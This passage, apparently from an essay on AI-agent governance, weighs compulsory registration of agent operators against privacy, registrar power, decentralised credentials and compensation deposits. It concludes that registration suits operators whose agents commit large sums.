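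Privacy is a serious objection to registering personal agents, which may handle medical appointments or political correspondence. A register could disclose names only to someone with a valid legal claim, much as some countries do with vehicle number plates. It would also need to avoid recording what the agents did. But the names can still leak, and a government that holds the register may later widen the grounds for disclosing them.

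An authority that registers operators also controls who may operate, and it could shut out a critic or a competitor by delaying or cancelling their registration. A single system for all agents would concentrate this power the most. The law could limit it by requiring the registrar to accept anyone who proves their identity, give a reason for every removal, and allow appeals. Registration would then identify the operator without assessing the quality of the agent.

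Decentralised identity is supposed to answer both objections. Several independent issuers would check operators and give them signed credentials, so no single office could shut an operator out. An agent could prove that an issuer had verified its operator without revealing the operator's name. But a victim could obtain compensation only if an issuer knew the name and was willing to release it. Reid and colleagues report that the technical standards are mature but that agents lack a widely trusted issuer. Credentials are also hard to cancel, because without a central provider there is no dependable way to tell everyone who might check them. Current systems make credentials expire quickly instead, which doesn't suit agents that run for months.

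In some cases a victim could be compensated without knowing who the operator is. If an unknown courier has to deposit $1,000 before its agent may report losses, the deposit would cover two refunds of $480, but not a third. The shop would still need the operator for an explanation or a repair to the agent.

The case for compulsory registration is reasonably strong for operators whose agents can commit large total sums to strangers, provided that payment services and marketplaces check the registration before they act. The case for requiring everyone who runs an agent to register is weak, because the cost and loss of privacy would be certain, while the operators most likely to do deliberate harm would not register. Even without such a law, the shop can refuse to pay a refund based on a claim from an agent whose operator it can't identify.
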